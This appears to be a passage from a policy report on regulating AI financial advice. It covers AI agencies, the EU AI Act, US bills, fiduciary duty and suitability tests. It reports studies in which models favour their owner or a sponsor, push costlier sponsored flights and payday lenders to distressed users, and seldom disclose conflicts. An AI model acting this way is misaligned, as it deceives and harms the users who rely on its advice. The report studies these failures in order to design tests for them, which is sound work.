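Model developers can also change their rules without anyone's permission. In October 2026, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the root level, where nobody could override it, to the user level. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although it may have made little practical difference. FINRA would have had to file a comparable change to its own rules with the SEC.

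## What would a new AI agency add?

An agency with powers over model developers could have made OpenAI justify moving its rule on side effects before it did so, which the FCA and MLCommons cannot do. A new agency would have legal authority over the model itself, and could apply the same definition of harm to every profession that uses it. But the agencies legislators have designed so far would mostly use this power to prevent catastrophes, such as large cyberattacks, and would leave the quality of professional advice to existing regulators.

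### One fault in many professions

Suppose the update that stopped the wealth manager's tool from asking about retirement also stopped a clinic's tool from asking about allergies and a law firm's tool from asking when the client received a court notice. Each profession's regulator would see what looked like a few careless firms, and none would have reason to suspect a common cause.

The firms themselves might not notice the fault. If it causes a bad answer in one conversation in 1,000 and a firm's tool handles 500 conversations a month, the firm can expect one bad answer every two months, which looks like chance. Across 2,000 such firms, there would be about 1,000 bad answers a month.

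Mills found that UK financial firms depend on a few mostly American models and a few cloud companies. An outage or a deterioration in one model could affect all its users at once. Firms that use similar models for lending might also withdraw from the same group of customers at the same time. Regulators have limited knowledge of which firms share a supplier, so Mills wants them to map these dependencies and test how the systems behave together under stress.

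Mills concludes that the UK's existing regulators must coordinate because the country has no dedicated AI regulator. He does not ask for a new agency. Kirk, Toms and colleagues explain in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that this coordination would include a joint plan for responding to AI incidents that affect the whole financial system. The FCA already meets the UK's data protection, competition and communications regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. But the forum has no legal powers of its own, and none of its members licenses doctors or lawyers.

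Better coordination might be enough to find the fault. If every regulator recorded which version of a model was behind each incident, a shared register would make the pattern fairly easy to spot. The regulators would still have to persuade the developer to fix the model, or tell thousands of firms to stop using it.

### The European Union's two layers

The EU already has a regulator with power over developers. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

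The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Systemic risks come from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale and significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Steering hundreds of thousands of savers into the same fund might conceivably qualify, but a single unsuitable recommendation would not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that requires them always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but the code has no category for unsuitable advice.

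The Act addresses finance more directly. Its list of high-risk uses includes scoring people's creditworthiness and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. The companies that build these systems must manage risks, use appropriate data and make human oversight possible. Banks and insurers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. These duties mainly protect people from being unfairly refused credit or cover. A credit-scoring system could meet all these requirements and still help a bank sell someone an unsuitable loan.

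Investment advice is not on the list. The Commission can add uses in areas the list already covers, but only if they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as seriously as the existing ones. A loss of savings does not fit that test well. The Act also bans AI that causes significant harm by deceiving people or exploiting their age or economic situation. This can include financial harm, but the chatbot that answered the pension question failed to ask the man something, and did not deceive or exploit him.

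The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring and insurance to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Once they start, a bank's current supervisor will normally enforce them, and the bank can meet some of them by following existing financial rules on governance. Financial law also continues to govern suitability. In May 2024 the EU's securities regulator reminded investment firms that their duty to act in clients' best interests applies when they use AI.

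The EU has added a regulator for AI models without giving it the job of defining good advice. This preserves the financial supervisors' expertise, but Mills notes that the overlap with existing sector rules makes the AI Act more complex to apply.

### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no equivalent law, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had made three substantial proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

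| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | What developers would face |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for some harms to third parties |

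The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control over how companies develop models. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grow. No financial regulator has comparable power over a developer. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

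The bills' supporters talk mainly about threats to public safety. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement of the SAFE AI Act's outline by the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, mentions public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, but not professional advice. The draft's liability rule would cover unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. That would probably not help the man with the pension, because he was the chatbot's user, not a third party.

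The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* lists the terms the draft defines, including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "model weight". None of the listed terms covers advice, clients, suitability or fiduciary duty. The draft also left most deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026), so it would have done little to regulate a bank that used a model to advise savers.

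Catastrophic risk usually means death, serious injury or property damage on a very large scale. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from a single incident. The law also requires the harm to have one of a few listed causes, such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon of mass destruction. Bad pension advice is not a listed cause, though its losses could reach $1 billion. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about 14,000 savers losing £54,000 each. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft did not require a single incident, which would make it easier to add up losses like these.

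A broader definition of harm is possible. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies. A court might apply such a duty to careless financial advice, depending on how Congress worded it. But the draft would also have overridden state AI laws, possibly removing some existing protections for clients.

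Consumer groups have also concentrated on catastrophic risk. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked for binding standards set by the government instead of by AI companies. They wanted mandatory independent audits and also mentioned child safety on chatbots, but they did not raise professional advice.

New legal terms can also take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a "critical" incident that companies must report four years after Congress passed it. US brokers have had a suitability rule since the 1930s, and decades of disciplinary cases show what it means. An agency that wrote its own definition of unsuitable advice would lose the guidance of those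 cases.

None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act's July version would have overridden some, but it left states free to regulate how businesses deploy AI, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. Professional licensing rules mostly apply at deployment, so laws such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy could probably remain in force alongside a new federal agency.

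### Licensed private verifiers

Two of the three proposals rely on private organisations to evaluate models. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a more ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would choose the outcome it wanted and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to hire one but could choose which, so the private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that did not achieve the outcome.

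For pension advice, the government might set a maximum share of unsuitable recommendations, and private regulators with financial expertise would devise the tests. This could work well if everyone agreed on what "unsuitable" meant. But if the government didn't define it, the regulators could compete for developers' business by adopting whichever definition developers found easiest to meet.

The UK has a loosely similar system for lawyers. The Legal Services Board oversees several regulators, and a conveyancing firm, which handles property sales, can sometimes choose which one regulates it. But these regulators apply duties that courts and professional bodies developed over a long period before the board existed. A verifier for AI advice would have no comparable body of decisions about chatbots.

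California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have kept verification voluntary but given developers of certified AI models and applications a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. Private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have issued the certificates. Bodies seeking approval would have had to explain how they would address risks such as cyberattacks, malign persuasion and weapons of mass destruction. They could have tailored their plans to one part of the AI market, so a group of pension specialists could in principle have applied. But courts often treat a bad investment as a purely financial loss, not property damage, so the defence might have been of little use to the developer of a pension chatbot.

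The July version of the FRONTIER Act used verifiers for a narrower task. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, licensed organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, and a separate auditor would check that the company followed it. The *Trahan Obernolte AI framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, was written for the June draft and argues that private verifiers can adapt faster than a federal regulator. That is plausible for techniques such as testing whether a model can write malicious code. Faster adaptation is less of an advantage for a duty like suitability, which has changed slowly even though the methods may change quickly.

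Verifiers also have a conflict of interest if the companies they judge can choose and pay them. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Regulators had made this worse by writing the ratings into their own rules, which gave investors a reason to rely on them.

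The July bill would have weakened two possible checks on verifiers. The bill tracker PolicyRisk reports that the bill gave verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, except in cases of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. The exception would not have covered someone who lost only money. The bill also exempted assessment reports given to the government from freedom of information requests, so an outside adviser could not have used one to find out how a verifier reached its verdict.

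Some private auditing may begin without legislation. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier model developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Could AI approval work like drug approval?

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. He argued that courts would be too slow and inconsistent to deal with dangerous algorithms after they had caused harm. His agency would classify algorithms by how predictable and explainable they were, set performance standards, and require approval before companies could sell the riskiest ones. It could also approve an algorithm for certain uses only and penalise anyone who used it for others.

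Drug approval depends on a stated use. A company names a disease and a group of patients, then runs controlled trials with a measurable endpoint, such as a fall in blood pressure. The FDA decides whether the benefits for that use outweigh the risks. A general-purpose model has no stated use until somebody deploys it. The chatbot's developer did not offer it as a pension adviser, and no single endpoint could cover pension advice, a diagnosis and a contract.

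An agency could test every professional use separately, but the work would grow with the number of tasks and models. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers are unacceptable, it would need about 300 conversations without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For 1,000 professional tasks, it would need 300,000 conversations per model, and experts would have to read them. Testing the more than 20 frontier models that Mills counted would have taken over six million conversations.

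An agency can test for dangerous capabilities before release much more easily than it can test whether financial advice is suitable. It can check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon without knowing who will eventually use the model. Whether a fund is suitable depends on the client, so the agency would have to invent clients for the test. This is probably one reason the new bills concentrate on catastrophic risk, along with the greater harm catastrophes cause.

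The comparison works better for specialised tools. The FDA already authorises AI medical devices for stated uses, and can approve in advance a manufacturer's plan for software changes. A regulator could treat a wealth manager's pension tool the same way. The stated use might be advising people within ten years of retirement, and the endpoint might be the share of recommendations that a panel of advisers considered suitable. But the FCA could run such a scheme itself, since it already authorises the firm and writes the suitability rules.

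The FDA also leaves state medical boards and courts to judge whether a doctor has treated a patient competently. US doctors may, for example, prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use. An AI agency closely modeled on drug approval would therefore still leave professional regulators to define good advice. It would also be designed for products that reach clients through a professional, as prescription drugs reach patients through a doctor, but the man with the pension had nobody in that role.

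### Expertise, capture and consistency

A new agency's legal powers would matter little if it lacked staff. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposed framework that required CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if the evaluation was late, so the requirement's strength depended on CAISI's capacity. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar criticism of the July bill. An agency that struggled to test for cyberattacks would be unlikely to hire pension specialists, doctors and trial lawyers as well.

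Borrowing experts from existing regulators would reduce this problem but not remove the duplication. A bank whose chatbot gave bad advice might have to report the same incident to both the AI agency and its financial supervisor, and the two could disagree about whether it was serious. The EU makes the financial supervisor responsible for both sets of rules, which seems better for banks than a separate AI inspector, but this would not help with a general-purpose chatbot that no bank had deployed.

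A new AI agency could be more vulnerable to capture by AI developers but less vulnerable to capture by the professions. The FCA regulates about 42,000 businesses, so no single one can easily dominate it, while an agency for frontier models might oversee fewer than a dozen developers and recruit many of its experts from them. But an AI agency would have much less reason to protect a profession's income. It would probably have been less sympathetic than a board of dentists to the North Carolina dentists who tried to stop cheaper competitors from whitening teeth.

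Consistent definitions are useful for some purposes, such as reporting incidents on a common form and rating their severity on a common scale. They can be harmful where professions have good reasons to differ. A US bank that suspects a customer of money laundering must report it to the government and may not tell the customer. A lawyer who learns of a client's past crime must usually keep it secret. If an AI agency applied a single confidentiality rule to both, the rule would be wrong for one of them.

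The more distinctive benefit is power over developers, which an agency could use without defining good advice. For example, it could require developers to warn deployers before changing a model and to keep the old version available while deployers test the new one. The wealth manager would then have time to check whether its tool still asks clients when they plan to retire.

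## Can fiduciary duty be stated as a definition of harm?

About half of fiduciary duty can be stated as a definition of harm. A fiduciary must be both loyal and careful. Loyalty can be turned fairly easily into a test that an engineer can run without financial training, but care depends on professional judgement about each client. Also, when a general-purpose chatbot gives the advice, there may be nobody who legally owes the duty.

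### What an adviser owes a client

The main official account of the duty in the US is the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). Neither the Investment Advisers Act nor any SEC rule defines the duty. Some commenters on the draft asked for a rule, but the SEC declined because it wanted a principle flexible enough to cover both a one-off financial plan and the continuous management of a large fund. "Robo-advisers", which give automated advice online, owe their clients the same duty as human advisers.

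The duty of care requires advisers to give advice in the client's best interest. An adviser to an ordinary saver must ask about the client's finances, experience and goals, recommend only what suits them, and keep monitoring the investments if the relationship is ongoing. The duty of loyalty forbids advisers to put their own interests ahead of the client's. They may still make money from their advice, as long as doing so does not make the advice worse.

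An adviser can breach the duty of loyalty even if the client gains. The philosopher Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the example of a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she personally profits from. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because she had a reason to choose it that had nothing to do with the beneficiary. US law is similar. According to Interactive Brokers' *Spotlight Investment Advisers Act of 1940 Fiduciary Duty*, an adviser can be liable under the Act even if the client loses no money and the adviser meant no harm.

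The SEC is concerned with any conflict of interest that might influence an adviser "consciously or unconsciously", and negligence is enough to violate one of the Act's two main anti-fraud provisions. This approach to intent suits AI because, if a model favoured its firm's products, a regulator could act against the firm without deciding whether the model intended to favour them.

### What disclosure can cure

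An adviser must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. If the client consents, the conflict itself is not a breach, but the advice must still be in the client's best interest.

The SEC does not let a firm that earns commission on a fund say only that it "may" have a conflict. The firm could instead say that it earns 1% a year if the client picks this fund and nothing if the client picks the other. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to an ordinary saver, the firm must remove it or reduce it until it can be explained.

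The SEC is more lenient about consent. A client can consent by staying with the adviser, and the adviser doesn't have to check that the client understood. But advisers cannot rely on consent if they knew, or should have known, that the client did not understand. This exception could matter more for AI tools, because they keep a record of every question that shows a client is confused about fees.

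A client cannot waive the duty as a whole. A registered adviser could not avoid it by stating in its app's terms of service that it is not a fiduciary. Under AILuminate, by contrast, a disclaimer is enough for financial advice to pass. The UK goes further on one conflict of interest. Since the end of 2012 it has banned financial advisers from taking commission from fund providers on new retail investment advice, even if the client agrees.

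### Changing only the adviser's payoff

Suppose a saver has £100,000 to invest for 20 years, and a wealth manager's AI tool can recommend either of two funds. They hold the same shares and return 5% a year before fees. One charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.2%, so the saver would end up with

£100,000 × 1.048²⁰ ≈ £255,000

in the cheaper fund, but only

£100,000 × 1.038²⁰ ≈ £211,000

in the dearer one. The dearer fund costs the saver about £45,000. But the saver's money still more than doubles, so the saver may never complain.

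An engineer can test a model for loyalty by running the same conversation about two funds twice, changing only the system prompt, which contains the deployer's instructions to the model. The first prompt states that the deployer earns nothing from either fund, and the second that it earns commission on the more expensive one. The commission comes out of the fund's existing fee, so the saver's costs are the same in both versions. Only what the deployer earns has changed, so the recommendation should stay the same, and a model that switches to the more expensive fund fails the test.

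Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the engineer needs many runs:

loyalty gap = share recommending the dearer fund with commission − share recommending it without.

With 100 conversations of each kind, a gap of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance if the model picks each fund about half the time. To detect a gap of one percentage point, the engineer would need about 19,000 of each. That larger test is worth running for a widely used tool, because if commission moved 1% of its 100,000 clients to the more expensive fund, those clients would end up about £45 million worse off in total.

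The engineer should also try paying commission on the cheaper fund, because a model might learn to avoid whatever pays its deployer, which would not be loyalty either. The SEC says an adviser cannot meet its duty just by picking the product that is cheapest or pays the adviser least. A more expensive investment can be right for a client if something else about it justifies the cost.

The recommendation should stay the same, but the rest of the answer should change because the client needs to know about the commission. A second check can test for a specific disclosure whenever a conflict exists.

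*The Point of No Return* (2026) uses a simpler definition in an experiment with AI advisers paid by commission. It counts a recommendation as deceptive if the recommended product has the highest commission, lowest expected return and highest volatility of those available. Recommendations are very easy to grade this way, but the definition works only when one product is plainly worse than the others, which is much less common outside an experiment.

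Both definitions also help answer the objection that nobody understands AI models well enough to hold them to a duty of loyalty. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, an opinion piece from The Capitol Forum, responds that such opacity would be a reason not to deploy the models. That may be too hasty, because a regulator can't see inside a human adviser's head either, but it can compare what the adviser recommends with what the adviser earns.

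### What the payoff test misses

The test detects only advice that changes with the payoff. The table compares its verdicts with the duty that a US adviser owes.

| What the tool does | Payoff test | Fiduciary duty |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the dearer fund for commission and says nothing | Fails | Breach of loyalty |
| Switches to the dearer fund but fully explains the commission | Fails | Still a breach, unless something else justifies the fee |
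| Always recommends the deployer's own expensive fund | Passes | Probably a breach |
| Recommends shares to everyone without asking about retirement | Passes | Breach of care |

The chatbot that answered the man with the pension could belong in the last row. It may have met the duty of loyalty, since nothing in the case suggests that its developer earned money from the fund.

The third row is a problem because bias can come from outside the prompt. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many robo-advisers earn money from funds run by affiliated companies, and from placing clients' spare cash in accounts that pay below-market interest. If the firm offers only its own funds, its tool will recommend them regardless of any instructions about commission in the system prompt. A regulator would have to examine the list of funds as well as the model.

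Models can also pick up preferences in training that are unrelated to anyone's payoff. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly chose well-known brands when products were otherwise identical, though any difference in quality removed this dominance. Two index funds that track the same market can be almost identical, so a model might rarely recommend a new provider's fund, even if no one paid to influence the recommendation.

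The test is stricter than the law in one respect. If two funds are equally good for a client, an adviser who has disclosed the commission and obtained consent can probably choose the one that pays it. A model that did this would still fail the test. A regulator could reasonably accept that, because the test is much easier to enforce than a rule that depends on whether two funds are equally good.

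### What happens when a model knows who owns it

*FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of this kind on eleven models. The researchers gave each model price data and social media posts about a company whose share price rose and one whose price fell, and asked which was the better investment. The system prompt told the model that one of the companies had developed it. Half the prompts also included a reminder to be aware of transparency. The table shows how often six of the models chose the rising company under each of the four prompts.

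| Model | Developed by rising company | Developed by falling company | Rising company, with reminder | Falling company, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 88.7% | 93.5% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93.5% | 93.4% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 78.8% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.9% | 81.7% | 87.4% | 80.5% |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 | 91.2% | 84.8% | 83.6% | 84.5% |

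Most of the eleven models were slightly disloyal. Telling a model that it belonged to the falling company reduced its choice of the rising one by at most seven percentage points, and in a few cases had no effect or slightly increased it. If the 2,560 questions were split equally among the prompts, gaps of a point or two could easily be chance.

Hu and colleagues also report, on weak evidence, that the reminder about transparency backfired. Among models told that they belonged to the falling company, the reminder made six less likely to choose the rising company and five more likely.

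The results on disclosure are much worse. The models mentioned who owned them in only 0.5% to 14.1% of cases. The highest figure comes from a model whose long written reasoning counted as disclosure, although a client might never see it. The task asked only for a choice between two companies, which did little to prompt disclosure, but an adviser has a duty to disclose whether or not the client asks.

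This test also has no client, so it cannot show whether an investment was in anyone's best interest. A payoff test would miss the kind of bias found in another part of the same benchmark, where some models strongly preferred certain industries when asked to fill in "buy" or "sell" for a company with no other information. The results cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

### What happens when a deployer asks for favours

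*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that gently encouraged 23 models to favour a sponsor, whereas earlier tests only told the model who owned it. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. Goodie, a marketing company, reports rates from the study ranging from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. A customer flying to Mumbai could choose a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81% across models. The researchers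 picked the sponsors at random, so a general preference for certain airlines is unlikely to explain the result.

In a second experiment, the customer had already asked to book the cheaper flight. The open models still brought up the sponsored one in 42% of cases, and in 72% of those they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship. In a third experiment, which was closer to financial advice, Maier and colleagues told the models to promote payday lenders, then had a user describe being in financial distress. The open models promoted a lender in 958 of 1,000 conversations, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200.

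These effects are far larger than those in the ownership test, probably because the prompts included requests for favours instead of just a statement of fact. That makes them less surprising, since developers train models to follow a deployer's instructions. But a fiduciary would have to refuse such an instruction, and a model that obeys every deployer can be loyal to the client only to the extent that the deployer wants.

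Pressure from the client seems to be less of a problem. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested seven leading models in 3,360 conversations about investments, some of them fraudulent. None endorsed a fraudulent investment, even when the investor was eager to buy. Members of the public who played the adviser endorsed 13–14% of the fraudulent investments.

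In the flight experiment, most of the bias disappeared when the customer asked for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. The open models then chose the sponsored flight only 1% of the time, and the OpenAI models never did, so the models could evidently tell which flight was better. A saver who doesn't suspect a conflict of interest won't think to ask for a table, but a regulator could require tools to compare costs before they recommend a fund. This requirement would not help with payday loans, because the product itself is dangerous.

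### Who is the fiduciary?

If a registered adviser deploys the model, the adviser owes the duty, but the position is different for a general-purpose chatbot. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. It proposes that an AI agent acting as a fiduciary should disclose its conflicts, eliminate them or refuse to serve the user. But a model cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so a company would have to answer for it.

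Lange argues that the fiduciary should be the developer, or whichever company controls the relevant part of the system. Developers decide how a model behaves, what it remembers and when to change it. Users can't inspect these decisions, and they come to rely on the model as they share more with it. Lange accepts that this power and reliance are not enough to create a fiduciary relationship, since employers also have power over employees. The relationship comes from an undertaking to act for the other person, which a developer gives by designing an assistant that appears attentive to the user's interests and invites trust.

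Four duties then follow. The examples in the last column apply them to investment advice.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Keep its commercial interests from shaping the system at users' expense | Training a model to favour funds that pay the developer |
| Care | Look for harms that users cannot see themselves | Never checking what the model tells savers close to retirement |
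| Candour | Disclose important facts and changes | Not announcing an update that stops the model asking about retirement |
| Good faith | Change the system only for purposes that users would expect | Steering everyone into ethical funds because the developer approves of them |

According to Lange, a developer has a conflict of interest if it trains a model to keep people using it, because what holds their attention may not help them. The developer must eliminate the conflict if possible. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, for example by separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who decide how the model treats users. If neither works, it must stop the activity. This requirement is stricter than the SEC's 2019 standard, which accepts disclosure and consent, and closer to the proposal on predictive analytics that the SEC withdrew in 2025.

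The payoff test can't detect this kind of conflict. An engineer can change a commission in the prompt, but the developer's interest in engagement has already shaped the model, so a fair comparison would require a second model trained without that influence. Lange acknowledges a similar difficulty, noting that a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas engagement can be part of what a model learns to maximise.

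The argument also fits the man with the pension less well than it first appears, because it concerns relationships that develop over time. The developer would probably owe him all four duties if he had used the chatbot for months and told it about his plans, but might owe him none if he had asked one question and left, even though he could lose just as much money. Financial regulation avoids this problem because a single personal recommendation can create a duty.

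### Users and shareholders

Lange's proposal is a narrower version of one the legal scholar Jack Balkin made in 2016. Balkin proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to the people whose data they hold, similar to those of doctors and lawyers. In the best-known criticism, published in 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a company that depends on advertising has interests fundamentally opposed to those of its users, that the duty would be hard to enforce, and that adopting it could distract from stronger measures such as competition law.

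They also pointed to a conflict with duties to shareholders. Under Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If a chatbot earns more by keeping users talking or by recommending a sponsor's fund, directors would have to serve both users and shareholders, whose interests would conflict.

A developer's duty to its shareholders need not prevent it from owing a fiduciary duty to users. Directors may not break the law to increase profits, so if a statute made developers owe duties to users, shareholders could not insist on a breach. Large listed investment firms already have shareholders and still owe their clients a fiduciary duty. Without such a statute, however, only the duty to shareholders has legal force. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a wider public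 purpose, but generally only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so.

The objection about business models is harder to answer. A wealth manager that charges clients a fee can give up commissions and still make money, but the developer of a free chatbot has to earn its income from someone other than the user. Lange responds by limiting the duty to assistants that people rely on and treating it as an addition to regulation, not a substitute. An even narrower duty, covering only personal recommendations of financial products, would be easier to enforce because it would not require a developer to give up advertising altogether.

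### Who should define loyalty?

Professional regulators are best placed to define this duty. The SEC has decades of cases on what counts as a conflict and as adequate disclosure. It can also require a registered adviser to reveal what it earns from each product, and an engineer has to know that a payoff exists before varying it. A consortium such as MLCommons could then write the paired conversations and publish the results, since the grading takes little financial knowledge.

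Developers should have the least say in the definition, because fiduciary duty exists to restrain interests like theirs. They would still have to implement much of the duty, since only they can keep engagement targets out of training and teach a model to refuse a deployer's request to favour a sponsor. For general-purpose chatbots, a legislature would first have to impose the duty. It could then let the financial regulator define disloyal advice and give an AI agency the power to inspect what the developer had trained the model to maximise.

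## Can suitability rules be turned into checkable tests?

The chatbot that recommended the share fund might pass every test of loyalty. Its mistake was to give a man advice based on almost no information about him, which suitability rules forbid. An engineer can test fairly easily whether a model collects the facts it needs and whether its advice changes with those facts. But the rules do not specify a correct portfolio for each client, so a model could pass these tests and still recommend something an experienced adviser would reject.

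### What the rules require

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* gives US brokers three main duties. Under "reasonable-basis" suitability, a broker must understand a product well enough to believe it suits at least some investors. Under "customer-specific" suitability, the broker must have good reason to believe it suits the particular client. "Quantitative" suitability requires that a series of trades not be excessive for the client, even if each trade looks fine by itself. Brokers cannot disclaim any of these duties.

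For retail clients, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest replaced this rule in 2020. eCFR's *Regulation best interest* keeps the same three parts under the name "care obligation", but the recommendation must be in the client's best interest, and the broker must consider its costs as well as its risks and rewards.

The FCA puts its suitability rules in two chapters of its Handbook, COBS 9A for most investments and COBS 9 for much of the rest, including personal pensions. *COBS 9.2 Assessing suitability* requires a firm to take reasonable steps to ensure that a personal recommendation suits its client. COBS 9A derives from a duty in MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, under the title *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*.

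The US rules name nine facts about the client, while the UK and EU rules use three broader headings:

| UK and EU heading | Closest facts in the US rules |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and experience | Investment experience |
| Financial situation, including ability to bear losses | Financial situation and needs, other investments, tax status, liquidity needs |
| Investment objectives, including risk tolerance | Investment objectives, time horizon, risk tolerance |

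The ninth US fact, age, affects all three headings. A UK or EU firm that cannot obtain the necessary information must not make a recommendation. FINRA expects brokers to seek all nine facts unless they document a specific reason why one is irrelevant.

Suitability is narrower than fiduciary duty. SEC staff explain in *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care 2* that an investment adviser's fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship with a client, while Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. FINRA's suitability rule also doesn't rank suitable products. A cheap fund and an expensive one could both suit a client, and only a duty of loyalty would stop the broker from choosing the expensive one for its commission. Suitability is easier to test because it is narrower. A tester can usually judge one recommendation against what the client had said by then.

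### Sixty trades in a year

Quantitative suitability is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose an AI tool suggests 60 trades in a year to a client whose account averages $50,000. The client approves them all, and each costs $200, so the yearly cost is $12,000:

cost-to-equity ratio = yearly trading costs ÷ average equity = $12,000 ÷ $50,000 = 24%.

The investments would have to return 24% before costs for the client to break even. If they returned 5%, the client would lose $9,500, or 19% of the account.

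A program with access to the account records can work this out instantly. A guardrail that checks one conversation at a time would miss it, because each trade costs only 0.4% of the account.

FINRA names three possible signs of excessive trading: the cost-to-equity ratio; the turnover rate, which is a year's purchases divided by average equity; and in-and-out trading, where a client sells investments soon after buying them. But the rule sets no limit for any of these measures and states that "no single test defines excessive activity". Anyone who wants an automatic alarm must therefore choose a limit. The exact limit hardly matters for a cost-to-equity ratio of 24%, because very few clients could expect to earn that much. It matters more for a ratio of 8%, which could ruin a retired client but be tolerable for a rich one who trades for fun with a small part of their savings.

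FINRA can find a broker's trading excessive even if the client approved each trade, because in 2020 it dropped the requirement to show that the broker controlled the account. This matters for AI agents that prepare trades for a client to authorise, because a client who trusts the agent may approve everything.

A low ratio doesn't show that advice is suitable, however. The man with the pension would have made only one trade.

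### Does the model ask?

Whether a fund suits a client depends on facts that the client may not have mentioned. A tester can take a complete client file, delete one important fact, such as the retirement date, and have a second model play the client, revealing that fact only if the adviser model asks for it. The adviser model fails if it recommends a fund without asking. The tester should also include questions that need no personal facts, such as what a bond is, to catch a model that asks for personal details regardless of the question.

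Real users leave out a lot of financial detail. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot that knew nothing about them. The descriptions averaged 43 words. Only 34% included a dollar amount, and 30% mentioned retirement.

If a client is not asked about risk, a model's advice has to rest on an assumption about how much risk they will accept. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that GPT, Gemini and Llama models each had a different default risk tolerance, with Llama the most cautious. The advice given to a client who never mentions risk may therefore depend on which company's model they use.

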